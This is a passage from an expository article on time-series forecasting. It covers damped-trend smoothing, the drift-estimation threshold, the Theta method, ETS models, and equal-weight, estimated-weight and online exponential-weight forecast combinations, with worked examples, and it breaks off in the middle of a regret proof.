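Only the monthly series have test periods longer than eight steps, which is why errors can be lower at horizon 12 than at horizon 6. Damping reduced the mean error more than the median error, so much of the gain came from avoiding very large errors. In a sample of 111 of the series, the fitting procedure damped the trend in more than 70 percent of the quarterly and monthly series but only about 20 percent of the yearly series, most of which had strong trends.

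Starting values mattered even more than damping. The organisers of the competition found a mean error of 22.9 percent for Holt's method, rising to 48.3 percent at horizon 18. They set the starting values by running the method backwards through the series, which often produced negative initial forecasts. Gardner and McKenzie instead fitted a straight line to the training data, which reduced the mean error to 18.1 percent before any damping. This seems to conflict with Makridakis and Hibon's finding, also on series from that competition, that starting values hardly affect average accuracy. At the least, a bad starting trend can make forecasts less accurate when the method has few observations to correct it.

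Lewandowski's FORSYS, a commercial system then widely used in Europe, damped the trend in every series, and more heavily in noisier ones. It had the best median errors in the competition but a poor mean error, because damping left its forecasts far below the series that kept growing.

### When an estimated trend does more harm than good

Even a trend that never ends can make forecasts worse, because the forecaster has to estimate it. A random walk with drift is the simplest case. Each period the series moves by a constant μ plus a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the shocks are independent:

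$$y_t = y_{t-1}+\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_t$$

Over the next *h* periods, the series will move by *h*μ plus *h* shocks. A forecaster who ignores the drift repeats the last observation, and the mean squared error is

$$h^2\mu^2 + h\sigma^2$$

A second forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *n* changes. That average has a variance of σ²/*n*, and the forecast multiplies its error by *h*. The mean squared error is now

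$$h^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+h\sigma^2$$

The term *h*σ² is the same for both, because nobody can forecast the shocks. Estimating the drift therefore beats ignoring it only if

$$|\mu| > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The threshold doesn't depend on the horizon, so it is the same one month ahead and five years ahead. The drift has to exceed 0.204σ with 24 past changes and 0.071σ with 200. Below the threshold, a forecaster does better to ignore the drift, even if it is real.

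Estimating the drift adds more error at longer horizons. The addition is *h*/*n* of the unavoidable error, where *h* is the horizon and *n* is the number of observed changes. With 24 changes, that is 4 percent at one month and 50 percent at twelve. This fits the M1 results, where damping made little difference at short horizons and much more at long ones.

The forecaster can also multiply the estimated drift by some number *k* between 0 and 1. The mean squared error of the shrunken estimate is $(1-k)^2\mu^2 + k^2\sigma^2/n$. The first term is the bias from shrinking and the second is the remaining noise. Their sum is smallest at

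$$k = \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

At the threshold, the two terms in the denominator are equal and the best multiplier is one half. The multiplier rises towards 1 as the drift gets stronger or the history gets longer, and falls towards 0 as the series gets noisier.

Suppose the monthly changes in sales have a standard deviation of σ = 10 and the forecaster has 24 past changes, so the threshold is a drift of 2.04 units a month. The table gives the mean squared error of forecasts twelve months ahead.

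| True drift | Ignore the drift | Half the estimate | Full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 1,344 | 1,386 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,776 | 1,494 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 3,504 | 1,926 | 1,800 |

Using half the estimate is the best of the three when the true drift is between 0.58 and 1.73 times the threshold. Below that range, it is only slightly worse than the best option, but above it, the gap grows without limit as the drift gets stronger.

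### Applying the threshold to real series

*Notes on the random walk model* (Nau, 2014) examines two series that behave almost exactly like random walks. The daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro rose by an average of 0.0000887 a day from 1999 to 2009, with a standard deviation of 0.00775. Over 2,669 observations, that average is only 0.6 standard errors from zero. If it were the true drift, a forecaster would need about 7,600 trading days of data, or some 30 years, to make estimating it worthwhile. The S&P 500 share index rose by about 0.57 percent a month from 1950 to 2009, with a standard deviation of 4.2 percent. If that is the true drift, about 55 months of data are enough to make estimating it worthwhile.

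These figures use the average in place of the true drift, which can't be observed but is what the threshold applies to. Noise inflates the squared ratio of the estimate to its standard error, so when the true drift is exactly one standard error, the squared ratio averages 2, not 1. Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a common score for choosing between models, has the same cut-off. Under AIC, one additional parameter is kept when the squared ratio exceeds about 2, which is a test at the 16 percent significance level.

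The same reasoning applies to any variable a forecaster might add to a model. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021) find that a variable is worth keeping if its noncentrality, roughly its true effect measured in standard errors, exceeds one, and that this rule still holds when the series breaks just before or during the forecast period. In the survey by Petropoulos and colleagues, Hendry therefore recommends choosing variables for forecasting at a significance level of about 10 to 16 percent rather than the conventional 5 percent, which excludes too many useful variables.

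Holt's method has a higher threshold than a plain average because it relies mostly on recent changes. With α = 1, its trend is an exponentially weighted average of past changes. On a long random walk, that average has a variance of σ²β/(2 − β), the same as a plain average of (2 − β)/β changes. For β = 0.1 that is 19 changes, and the drift has to exceed 0.23σ. For β = 0.5 it is three changes, and the drift has to exceed 0.58σ, however many years of data there are. A large β helps only if the growth rate changes quickly.

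The random walk with drift is a poor guide in three situations. The first is when changes in the series are not independent. In Muth's series, the rises and falls from one-period noise cancel in the average, so the standard error of the estimated drift is smaller than σ/√*n* and the threshold is lower. The threshold is higher if rises tend to follow rises.

The second case is when the drift changes over time. With a constant drift, the best multiplier is the same at every horizon, so the calculation justifies a smaller slope but not a forecast that flattens out. Flattening makes sense if trends end. With φ = 0.9, the damped trend uses 90 percent of the estimated trend one step ahead, but an average of 54 percent per step over 12 steps and 24 percent over 36.

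Finally, a forecaster may know something that is not in the past values. Nau notes that the future drift of an exchange rate depends partly on policy. A signed contract or a planned shop opening can justify including a trend when 24 months of sales are not enough to establish one.

### The Theta method

The Theta method, which Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos published in 2000 and which won the M3 competition, uses half of an estimated trend by a less obvious route. Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016), in *Models for optimising the theta method*, set out its steps. The forecaster first tests for seasonality and removes it if the test finds any. Next comes a straight line *A* + *Bt* fitted to the whole series by least squares. The method then builds a second series that doubles every deviation from that line:

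$$Z_t = 2y_t-(A+Bt)$$

It extends the line, forecasts *Z* with SES, and averages the two forecasts with equal weights. Finally, it restores any seasonal pattern.

For the four months of sales, the fitted line is 8 + 1.9*t*, and the second series is 10.1, 12.2, 12.3 and 16.4. Applying SES to the second series, with α = 0.5 and a starting level of 10.1, gives a forecast of 14.06 for every future month. The line reaches 21.3 in month 7, so the average of the two forecasts for that month is 17.68.

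Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, noticed that the original description took several pages of algebra and that the forecasts were simply those of SES with drift. The drift is half the slope of the fitted line, because each further period raises the line by *B* and leaves the SES forecast unchanged. On a long series, the forecast comes to

$$\hat{y}_{n+h} = \ell_n+\frac{B}{2}\left(h-1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

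where $\ell_n$ is the ordinary SES level of the original series. The 1/α is there because SES lags a growing series by *B*/α at one step ahead, and the Theta method makes up half of that gap.

Half is the best multiplier for a drift at the threshold and a reasonable one for drifts near it. This may help explain why such a crude rule works on large collections of business series, many of which are short and noisy. But the match is only approximate, because the calculation assumes a random walk and a drift estimated from average changes, while the Theta method fits a line and smooths the level.

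The 2 in the formula for *Z* is the value of a parameter θ. The slope is multiplied by 1 − 1/θ, which is 0 for θ = 1 (giving SES), one half for θ = 2 and three quarters for θ = 4. According to *The Theta Model*, part of the documentation for the Python library statsmodels, θ only determines "how much the trend is damped". Fiorucci and colleagues estimated θ for each series and refitted the line as each observation arrived. With both changes, the method forecast the M3 series more accurately than the original did.

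The forecasts of the four methods for the sales example drift apart as the horizon grows:

| Months ahead | SES | Theta | Damped trend (φ = 0.9) | Holt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.00 | 15.78 | 16.98 | 17.56 |
| 3 | 14.00 | 17.68 | 19.64 | 21.44 |
| 12 | 14.00 | 26.23 | 26.59 | 38.88 |
| 36 | 14.00 | 49.03 | 30.64 | 85.38 |

Theta and the damped trend give nearly the same forecast one year ahead. By three years ahead, their forecasts are far apart because Theta's keeps rising in a straight line.

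An equal-weight average of SES and Holt also halves the trend. Its forecasts here are 17.72 at three months and 26.44 at twelve, almost the same as Theta's. An ensemble that mixes flat and trending forecasters therefore shrinks the trend even if none of its members does.

### Seasonal patterns and the ETS family

The Holt–Winters method has a third running estimate, a seasonal term $s_t$ for each month or quarter, and a third smoothing parameter, γ. In the additive version, the level update uses the observation minus the term from one cycle earlier:

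$$\ell_t = \alpha(y_t-s_{t-m})+(1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1})$$

$$s_t = \gamma(y_t-\ell_{t-1}-b_{t-1})+(1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m}$$

The trend equation stays the same, and the forecast adds the latest seasonal term for the month being forecast. The multiplicative version divides the observation by the seasonal term when updating the level and multiplies the forecast by it. For the shop whose December sales of 300 became 200 after seasonal adjustment, the additive term is 100 and the multiplicative term is 1.5. If the level later doubles to 400, the additive forecast for December is 500 and the multiplicative forecast is 600. Gardner and McKenzie (1989), in *Seasonal Exponential Smoothing with Damped Trends*, added damping to both versions. Damping flattens the trend and leaves the seasonal pattern in place.

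The version whose forecasts look better on a graph isn't always more accurate. *Exponential Smoothing* compares additive and multiplicative seasonal versions on arrivals in Australia from Japan, which fell after the mid-1990s. In a plot of one set of forecasts, the additive version exaggerates the seasonal swings as arrivals fall. But over many starting points and horizons of up to five quarters, the damped additive version had the lowest MASE, at 0.995, compared with 1.04 for the undamped multiplicative version, 1.07 for the damped multiplicative version, and 1.19 for a seasonal naive forecast with drift. The differences between the smoothing methods are small and come from a single series.

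The seasonal terms also add many values to estimate. Holt's method needs two smoothing parameters and two starting values. For monthly data, the seasonal version adds another smoothing parameter and twelve starting values, and it updates each month's term only once a year. Removing the seasonality first, as the Theta method does, leaves a simpler series for the smoothing method to forecast.

The ETS family puts all these methods into one scheme. *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) describes its 30 models. A model's code gives its error, trend and seasonality in that order, with N for none, A for additive, M for multiplicative and a lowercase d for damped.

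| Code | Method |
|---|---|
| ANN | Simple exponential smoothing |
| AAN | Holt's method |
| AAdN | Damped trend |
| AAA | Holt–Winters, additive seasonality |
| MAM | Holt–Winters, multiplicative seasonality and error |

Two kinds of error, five kinds of trend and three kinds of seasonality combine to give 30 models. A multiplicative trend grows by a percentage each period instead of a fixed amount. A multiplicative error is proportional to the forecast, so the range of likely outcomes widens as the forecast rises. With the same parameter values, the choice of error type changes that range but not the point forecast. Eleven of the 30 models can be hard to estimate or give infinite forecast variances at long horizons, and some software leaves them out by default. Models with multiplicative errors cannot handle series that contain zeros or negative values, so they are unsuitable for many slow-selling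 products.

Software can choose among the models for each series with a criterion such as AIC. Unless a damped model is among the candidates, the choice is between a full trend and none. Alternatively, one can fit the damped trend to every series and let estimation determine the parameters. Gardner and McKenzie did this in 2010 with the 3,003 series of the M3 competition. Only 43 percent of the fits used the full damped trend. Another 25 percent had β = 0 and φ below 1, which gives a fixed early drift that gradually dies out, and 10 percent were Holt's method. Fewer than 1 percent were plain SES.

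That last figure is weaker evidence about the series than it seems, because the fitting procedure minimised squared errors on the training data. An extra parameter can't increase those errors, so the procedure would rarely set the trend to exactly zero even if the trend was useless. The fits also depended heavily on the starting values. When Gardner and McKenzie took these from a line fitted to the whole training period instead of its first five observations, the share of full damped trends fell from 43 to 28 percent and that of Holt's method from 10 to 2 percent. The average sMAPE barely changed, from 13.5 to 13.8 percent.

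## Averaging simple forecasts with fixed weights

A forecaster who cannot tell whether SES, Holt's method or the damped trend suits a series can average the forecasts from all three. The organisers of the M4 competition used this equal-weight average as a benchmark and called it Comb. In the sales example, the three forecasts for three months ahead are 14, 21.44 and 19.64, so the Comb forecast is 18.36.

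Comb, like the average of SES and Holt's method, shrinks the trend much as damping does. Its forecast for 12 months ahead is 26.49, close to the damped trend's 26.59. After that, Comb keeps rising at about a third of Holt's slope, and its forecast for 36 months ahead is 43.34, compared with 30.64 for the damped trend.

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *The M4 Competition*, reported the results on the 100,000 series:

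| Method | Average sMAPE |
|---|---|
| SES | 13.09% |
| Holt | 13.77% |
| Damped trend | 12.66% |
| Comb | 12.55% |

Holt's method is the worst on its own, but Comb, which averages it with SES and the damped trend, is the best of the four. Comb beats the damped trend by less than 1 percent of the error. Its lead over the three members' average score of 13.17 percent is larger. These figures don't show whether an average of only SES and the damped trend would have done better or worse than Comb.

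Adding a less accurate method can improve an average if its errors differ enough from those of the other methods. Suppose the errors of Holt's method have a correlation of 0.8 with those of the average of SES and the damped trend. Giving Holt's method a third of the weight then lowers the mean squared error as long as the mean squared error of Holt's method alone is less than 32 percent above that of the two-method average. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 15 percent.

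### What averaging guarantees

If the weights are convex, the absolute error of the combined forecast is never larger than the weighted average of its members' absolute errors:

$$\Big|y-\sum_k w_k\hat{y}_k\Big| = \Big|\sum_k w_k(y-\hat{y}_k)\Big| \le \sum_k w_k\,|y-\hat{y}_k|$$

The first step works because the weights sum to one. The inequality holds because errors of opposite sign partly cancel, and it becomes an equality when all the members' errors have the same sign.

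The guarantee is that the combination does no worse than its members do on average, but it can do worse than the best one. If sales in month 7 of the example turn out to be 22, SES, Holt and the damped trend are too low by 8, 0.56 and 2.36 units. Comb's error equals the average of these, 3.64, and Holt's method alone would have done far better. If sales are 17, SES is 3 units too low, while Holt and the damped trend are 4.44 and 2.64 too high. Their absolute errors average 3.36, but Comb misses by only 1.36, less than any of its members.

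For squared error, the size of the gain is known exactly. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, write the mean squared error of a combination as

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{comb}} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{MSE}_k-\sum_{j<k} w_j w_k D_{jk}$$

where $D_{jk}$ is the mean squared difference between forecasts *j* and *k*. In the sales example, the second term is 10.04. Comb's squared error is therefore 10.04 below the average of its members' squared errors whether sales turn out to be 17, 22 or anything else. Disagreement between members always helps in this sense, but one easy way to add disagreement is to add a bad forecaster, which also raises the first term.

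The guarantee also holds for MASE, which divides absolute errors by a constant, but not for sMAPE, which has the forecast in its denominator. If the actual value is 100 and the forecasts are 100 and 300, their sMAPEs are 0 and 100 percent, which average 50 percent, but the combined forecast of 200 scores 67 percent. Violations this large require forecasts far above the actual value, but Comb's lead over its average member in the M4 table is still an empirical result rather than a mathematical necessity.

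### Airline passengers in 1953

*The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) started the modern literature on combining forecasts. It used two sets of monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles, one from Brown's exponential smoothing and the other from a method by Box and Jenkins, the statisticians who popularised ARIMA models. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the twelve pairs of errors. The mean squared errors were 196 for exponential smoothing, 188 for the Box–Jenkins method and 150 for the equal-weight average.

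The members' mean squared errors average 192. Averaging the forecasts reduces this by 42, which is a quarter of the mean squared difference between them, as in the formula above. More than half of that reduction comes from July, when exponential smoothing was 24 too high and the other method was 10 too low. The errors had opposite signs in only five of the twelve months. This is weak evidence for averaging, because the gain would have been much smaller without July.

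### The best fixed weights

Bates and Granger also worked out the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error. Suppose two forecasters have no systematic bias, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The best weight on the first forecaster is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

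and the second gets the rest. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the first is 0.84/1.24, or 0.677. The combined error variance is then 0.871, compared with 0.910 for equal weights and 1 for the better forecaster alone. Equal weights thus capture 70 percent of the possible improvement without using any information about who is better.

Any other weight *w* adds a penalty to the lowest variance:

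$$(w-w^*)^2\,\text{Var}(e_1-e_2)$$

The penalty for missing the best weight grows with the square of the distance from it, so weights close to the best one add little error. In the airline data, the best weights in hindsight were 0.475 and 0.525, and using them would have lowered the mean squared error of 150 by only about 0.1.

In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, equal weights beat the better forecaster only if the correlation between the errors is below 0.65. The best weight on the worse forecaster is negative when the correlation exceeds 0.83, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. With a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are 1.29 on the better forecaster and −0.29 on the worse. The two forecasters then make nearly the same errors, but the worse one's are larger, so subtracting some of its forecast cancels part of the shared error. Convex weights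 cannot be negative, so the best convex combination in this case drops the worse forecaster.

For *K* forecasters, let Σ be the matrix of the variances and covariances of their errors, and let **1** be a column of ones. The best weights are

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

The optimal weights are equal exactly when every row of Σ has the same sum. Forecasters with equal variances and equal correlations satisfy this condition, but so do many groups with unequal variances or correlations. Feng and colleagues call it the "Golden Criterion" and say that earlier work missed it, but Elliott had already stated it in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (2011).

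### The forecast combination puzzle

Nobody knows Σ for real forecasters, so the best weights have to be estimated from past errors. Simple averages have repeatedly beaten these estimated weights, a finding that the economists James Stock and Mark Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Some Statistical Results in the Combination of Forecasts* (1973) had already derived how much estimated weights vary from sample to sample and concluded that their unreliability made it doubtful whether combining would help much in practice.

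Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to this sampling error. In their clearest case, equal weights are best, so any estimated weight that differs from one half makes the forecast worse on average. If the best weight is not one half, estimating it helps only when the gain exceeds the loss in accuracy from sampling error.

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, put the two sides into one comparison. Let $V^*$ be the error variance with the best weights and $V_{\text{eq}}$ the variance with equal weights. In the most favourable conditions for estimation, *T* past errors are enough to make it worthwhile only if roughly

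$$V_{\text{eq}}-V^* > V^*\,\frac{K-1}{T}$$

In the two-forecaster example, the left side is 0.039 and the right side is 0.871/*T*, so it takes about 23 past errors for the gain from the best weights to offset the variance added by estimating them. With ten forecasters and 60 past errors, estimating the weights adds 15 percent of the lowest variance, which is often more than the best weights would save.

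Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations if one estimates weights at all. Each forecaster's weight is then proportional to the inverse of its mean squared error, an option that Bates and Granger had also proposed. With the true variances, this puts 0.590 on the first forecaster in the example and gives an error variance of 0.880, a little above the minimum of 0.871. Its estimated version is also much less noisy, because it depends only on the ratio of two variances. The table gives approximate error variances for normally distributed errors:

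| Past errors | Estimated best weights | Estimated, ignoring correlation | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.915 | 0.892 | 0.910 |
| 40 | 0.893 | 0.886 | 0.910 |
| 80 | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.910 |
| 160 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.910 |
| No limit | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.910 |

Ignoring the correlation starts to help with fewer than ten past errors, and the full formula, which includes the correlation, does better only with almost 70. This assumes that the forecasters' relative accuracy never changes. If it does, the older errors are misleading, and a longer history doesn't necessarily improve the weights.

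Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, treat the weights as random from the start. They object to the usual derivation, which treats the weights as fixed numbers and only afterwards replaces them with estimates. When the weights are random, the combined forecast can be biased even if its members are not, because the estimated weights and the forecasts come from the same data and may be correlated. Its variance is also usually larger than the formula for fixed weights implies, so the "best" combination may be worse than equal weights or even a single member.

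They measured both effects on simulated series in which each value depends on the previous two, with coefficients φ₁ and φ₂. One forecaster used only the previous value and the other only the value before that. Each weight came from 30 observations, and they repeated every experiment a million times. These are the error variances for four of the settings:

| φ₁, φ₂ | Equal weights | Ignoring correlation | Estimated best weights |
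|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.5, −0.8 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

The bias was negligible, and the harm came from the variance of the weights. When the methods were about equally accurate, estimating the best weights raised the error variance by 3 to 4 percent. In the last row it cut the variance by 16 percent, because one method's error variance was 5.26 and the other's was 2.32. But dropping the worse method would also have given 2.32, so nearly all of that gain came from moving weight away from the worse method rather than from fine-tuning the weights.

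### Better weights that nobody can detect

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle partly to the tests researchers use to compare combinations. Two combinations of the same members produce similar forecasts, and the members' own errors easily obscure the difference. In one simulation, the best weight on the first of two models was 0.25. A test of whether the estimated best weights beat equal weights detected the improvement less than half the time at every sample size under 1,000 observations, split evenly between fitting and testing.

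In the two-forecaster example, the best weights of 0.677 and 0.323 give an error variance 4 percent lower than equal weights do. Even a forecaster who knew these weights would need about 250 test periods, or more than 20 years of monthly data, to have an even chance of detecting the improvement. This assumes normally distributed errors and a standard one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

Smith and Wallis hold that an average is often more accurate than estimated weights, whereas Frazier and colleagues show that researchers may fail to notice when it is less accurate. Both can be true, at different sample sizes. In the example, estimating weights from 20 past errors makes forecasts meaningfully worse than the average. With 160 past errors, estimated weights give a meaningful improvement, but few tests would detect it. Smith and Wallis come close to Frazier and colleagues' point when they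 reexamine a study by Stock and Watson and conclude that the average's advantage had "no practical significance".

Frazier and colleagues propose estimating the weights and the members' settings together. For an ensemble of SES and Holt's method, that would mean searching for the values of α, β and the weights that minimise the combined forecast's error, instead of tuning each method on its own first. When they revisited a published exercise on daily S&P 500 returns, the forecast combination puzzle disappeared. But that exercise used thousands of observations. There is less reason to expect the same result with a few years of monthly sales, because a joint search means fitting more settings at once to far fewer observations.

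### How much there is to gain

The accuracy lost by estimating weights would not matter if the best weights were far better than equal ones. Elliott therefore examined how much forecasters differ in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict US output every quarter. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and most had similar error variances. He then formed 9,015 groups of three, estimated the best weights on the first two thirds of each group's shared history and tested them on the last third. Equal weights did better in more than half of the groups. When Elliott and Liao required a longer shared history, of more than 40 quarters, equal weights did better in about half of the 6,648 groups.

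They also looked for the case where averaging does worst, assuming that all forecasters are equally accurate, their errors are never negatively correlated and no weight is negative. In that case, the best combination drops some of the forecasters and averages the rest. Choosing which forecasters to drop requires far less estimation than a full set of weights, and the result agrees with the last row of the simulation by Claeskens and colleagues.

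Simple averaging may owe some of its good reputation to how researchers choose their examples. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that most published comparisons start from forecasts that have already been screened, so none is bad enough to ruin the average. Professional economists, for example, screen their own models before they answer a survey. Publication may add to the effect, since researchers have little reason to emphasize the simple average when it performs badly.

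### Recent attempts to beat the average

Feng and colleagues compromise between equal and estimated weights. They estimate the best weights on one period, then use a second period to decide how far to move them towards equality. Their test combined 13 predictors of the return on US shares above that on Treasury bills, from 1996 to 2019. One month ahead, the compromise had a mean squared error up to 5.41 percent lower than that of the historical average return, and it beat this benchmark even in cases where equal weights and estimated weights each did worse. At this horizon, the procedure made the weights nearly equal. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the estimated weights performed best. The overall gains shrank when they extended the data to the end of 2024.

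Liu and Vasnev keep the weights fixed and correct the combined forecast. In the 1953 airline data, the average forecast was too high for eight months in a row, from May to December. Adding half of the latest combined error to the next forecast would have reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than averaging had brought. This resembles the SES update, which also moves the forecast by a fraction of the last error. The example makes the method look better than it is, because the correlation between successive errors, about 0.54, comes from the same twelve months used to test the correction.

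In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a correction of about one half often improved the average forecast for the next quarter, but the benefit largely vanished for forecasts four quarters ahead. The correction also made estimated best weights competitive with the average, which suggests that persistent errors partly explained their weaker performance. The correction makes forecasts worse when errors do not persist. In a simulation where persistence dropped sharply halfway through, it raised the mean squared error by about 11 percent after the drop.

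*The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on many simulated series to avoid learning combination weights from a single short history. Each simulated series mixes an ETS series and an ARIMA series, with a random weight between 0 and 1. Because the true weights are known, the network can learn to estimate the weight and the best forecast directly. Its usefulness depends on how closely real series resemble the simulated mixtures.

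### Combining or selecting

Selecting one model is also a way of setting weights, since it gives that model a weight of 1 and the others 0. In the two-forecaster example, even a perfect choice gives an error variance of 1, against 0.910 for the average, and in practice the choice would sometimes be wrong. With selection, a small change in the data can also switch the forecast from a flat line to a steep trend, whereas an average changes gradually.

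An intermediate option is to turn a selection criterion into weights. The Akaike weight of a model is proportional to $\exp(-\Delta/2)$, where Δ is the difference between its AIC and the lowest AIC among the candidates. If SES, the damped trend and Holt's method had AIC values of 101, 100 and 104, selection would use the damped trend alone, while the Akaike weights would be 0.35 for SES, 0.57 for the damped trend and 0.08 for Holt's method. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kolassa got more accurate forecasts by combining exponential smoothing models with weights of this kind than by selecting one model with the same criterion.

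Combining is not always the right aim, and Qian and colleagues distinguish two situations. Sometimes the members' weaknesses offset one another and a mixture can beat them all. At other times one member is already about as good as any mixture, and including the others only makes the forecast worse. In their example of the second situation, one forecaster uses the variable that drives the series and the other always predicts a constant. If that variable accounts for half of the variance of the series, the equal-weight average has a mean squared error 25 percent above the good forecaster's, however long the history. Trying to match the best single member adds an unavoidable error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of members. With a long history, the error added by trying to find the best mixture grows nearly in proportion to that number.

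The median is another fixed rule, and one extreme forecast cannot move it far. Wang and colleagues find little agreement on whether it beats the mean. With only three members, as in Comb, the median is just the middle forecast. In the sales example, that is the damped trend forecast at every horizon.

### Near-duplicate members

An equal-weight average depends on which methods the forecaster includes. Adding a second, nearly identical copy of SES to Comb changes the three-month forecast from 18.36 to 17.27, because SES then has half the weight. Qian and colleagues cite this sensitivity to redundant members as one reason not to call the simple average robust.

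Extra copies also bring less and less benefit. If *K* forecasters have the same error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten forecasters reduces the variance by 9 percent, and adding more can never bring the reduction above 10 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging just three reduces it by 33 percent.

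For copies of SES with different smoothing parameters, Muth's model gives the correlations. Let *q* again be the variance of the level's moves relative to the noise. The covariance of the one-step errors of copies with parameters *a* and *b* is

$$\frac{q+a+b}{a+b-ab}$$

in units of the noise variance. For *q* = 1, the errors of copies with α = 0.5 and α = 0.55 have a correlation of 0.998. Between 0.5 and 0.8 the correlation is 0.95, which still looks too high for averaging to help. Yet averaging those two does nearly as well as the ideal parameter:

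| Members | Mean squared error, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 3.889 |
| α = 0.5 | 2.667 |
| α = 0.8 | 2.708 |
| Average of 0.5 and 0.8 | 2.622 |
| Average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | 2.756 |
| Best possible α (0.618) | 2.618 |

Averaging the two copies corrects both errors, since one responds a little too slowly for this series and the other a little too quickly. Adding the much slower copy with α = 0.2 makes the average worse than either of the other two members. If only the copies with α = 0.2 and α = 0.5 were combined, the best weight on the slower one would be −0.19.

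Estimated weights are even less reliable when two forecasters are nearly identical. If their errors have a correlation of 0.99 and equal standard deviations, the best weight on the first is 0.5. That weight rises to 0.995 if the second's standard deviation is 1 percent larger, and to 1.92 if it is 3 percent larger. No realistic history is long enough to estimate standard deviations that precisely, so the estimated weights vary widely even though the forecasts hardly differ.

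A forecaster who does not know *q* cannot tell which copies to drop. The equal-weight average of all three has a mean squared error 16 percent above that of the best copy when *q* is 0.01, and 31 percent above it when *q* is 10. That is much better than using the worst copy alone, but weights that adapt as the errors come in could reduce the error further.

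## Weights that follow each forecaster's past errors

Online aggregation updates an ensemble's weights after every observation, so nobody has to know in advance which method or smoothing parameter suits the series. Researchers also call it prediction with expert advice. Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part I*, describe a round in five steps:

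1. Each base forecaster issues a forecast.
2. The ensemble combines the forecasts with its current weights.
3. The actual value arrives.
4. A loss function, such as absolute or squared error, assigns a loss to each forecaster and to the ensemble.
5. The method shifts weight towards the forecasters with small losses, and the next round begins.

The weights Bates and Granger estimate rely on variances and correlations staying roughly constant. Online aggregation requires only that losses stay within some range, and assumes nothing about how the series or the forecasts are generated.

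### Exponential weights

The classic rule is the exponentially weighted average. Let $L_{j,t}$ be forecaster *j*'s total loss up to period *t*, and let *J* be the number of forecasters. The weight for the next round is

$$w_{j,t+1} = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{j,t}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{J} e^{-\eta L_{k,t}}}$$

The learning rate η is a positive number that sets how strongly losses affect the weights. Suppose SES, Holt's method and the damped trend have total losses of 6, 4 and 3, and η is 0.5. Their forecasts are the three-month-ahead forecasts from the earlier sales example.

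| | SES | Holt | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| exp(−0.5 × loss) | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.223 |
| Weight | 0.122 | 0.331 | 0.547 |
| Forecast | 14 | 21.44 | 19.64 |

The combined forecast is 19.55, compared with 18.36 for equal weights. The weights depend only on differences in total loss, so adding 10 to all three totals would not change them. Akaike weights have the same form, with AIC in place of the total loss and η = 0.5.

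The weights stay nearly equal when η is close to zero. With η = 5, the damped trend would have 99 percent of the weight, and the ensemble would in effect follow whichever forecaster had the smallest past errors. The right value of η also depends on the units. If a shop starts to record sales in thousands, its absolute errors shrink by a factor of 1,000, and η has to grow by the same factor to give the same weights.

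### A guarantee without a model

The ensemble's regret is its total loss minus that of the base forecaster that turned out best. Exponential weights keep the regret small on any series if the loss function is convex, as absolute and squared error are, and losses lie between 0 and some maximum *M*.

The proof follows a single quantity, the sum of the unscaled weights:

$$W_t = \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-\eta L_{j,t}}$$

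It starts at *J*, because all losses are then zero. After *T* rounds it is at least as large as the best forecaster's own term, so

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0} \ge -\eta L_{\text{best}} - \ln J$$

The sum also has to shrink whenever the ensemble does badly. In each round, it changes by a factor equal to the weighted average of $e^{-\eta \ell_j}$, where $\ell_j$ is forecaster *j*'s loss in that round. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits the logarithm of this average:

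$$\ln \sum_j w_j e^{-\eta \ell_j} \le -\eta \sum_j w_j \ell_j + \frac{\eta^2 M^2}{8}$$

Because the loss is convex, the ensemble's loss is no larger than the weighted average of its members' losses. Adding up the rounds and comparing the two limits on $W_T$ gives

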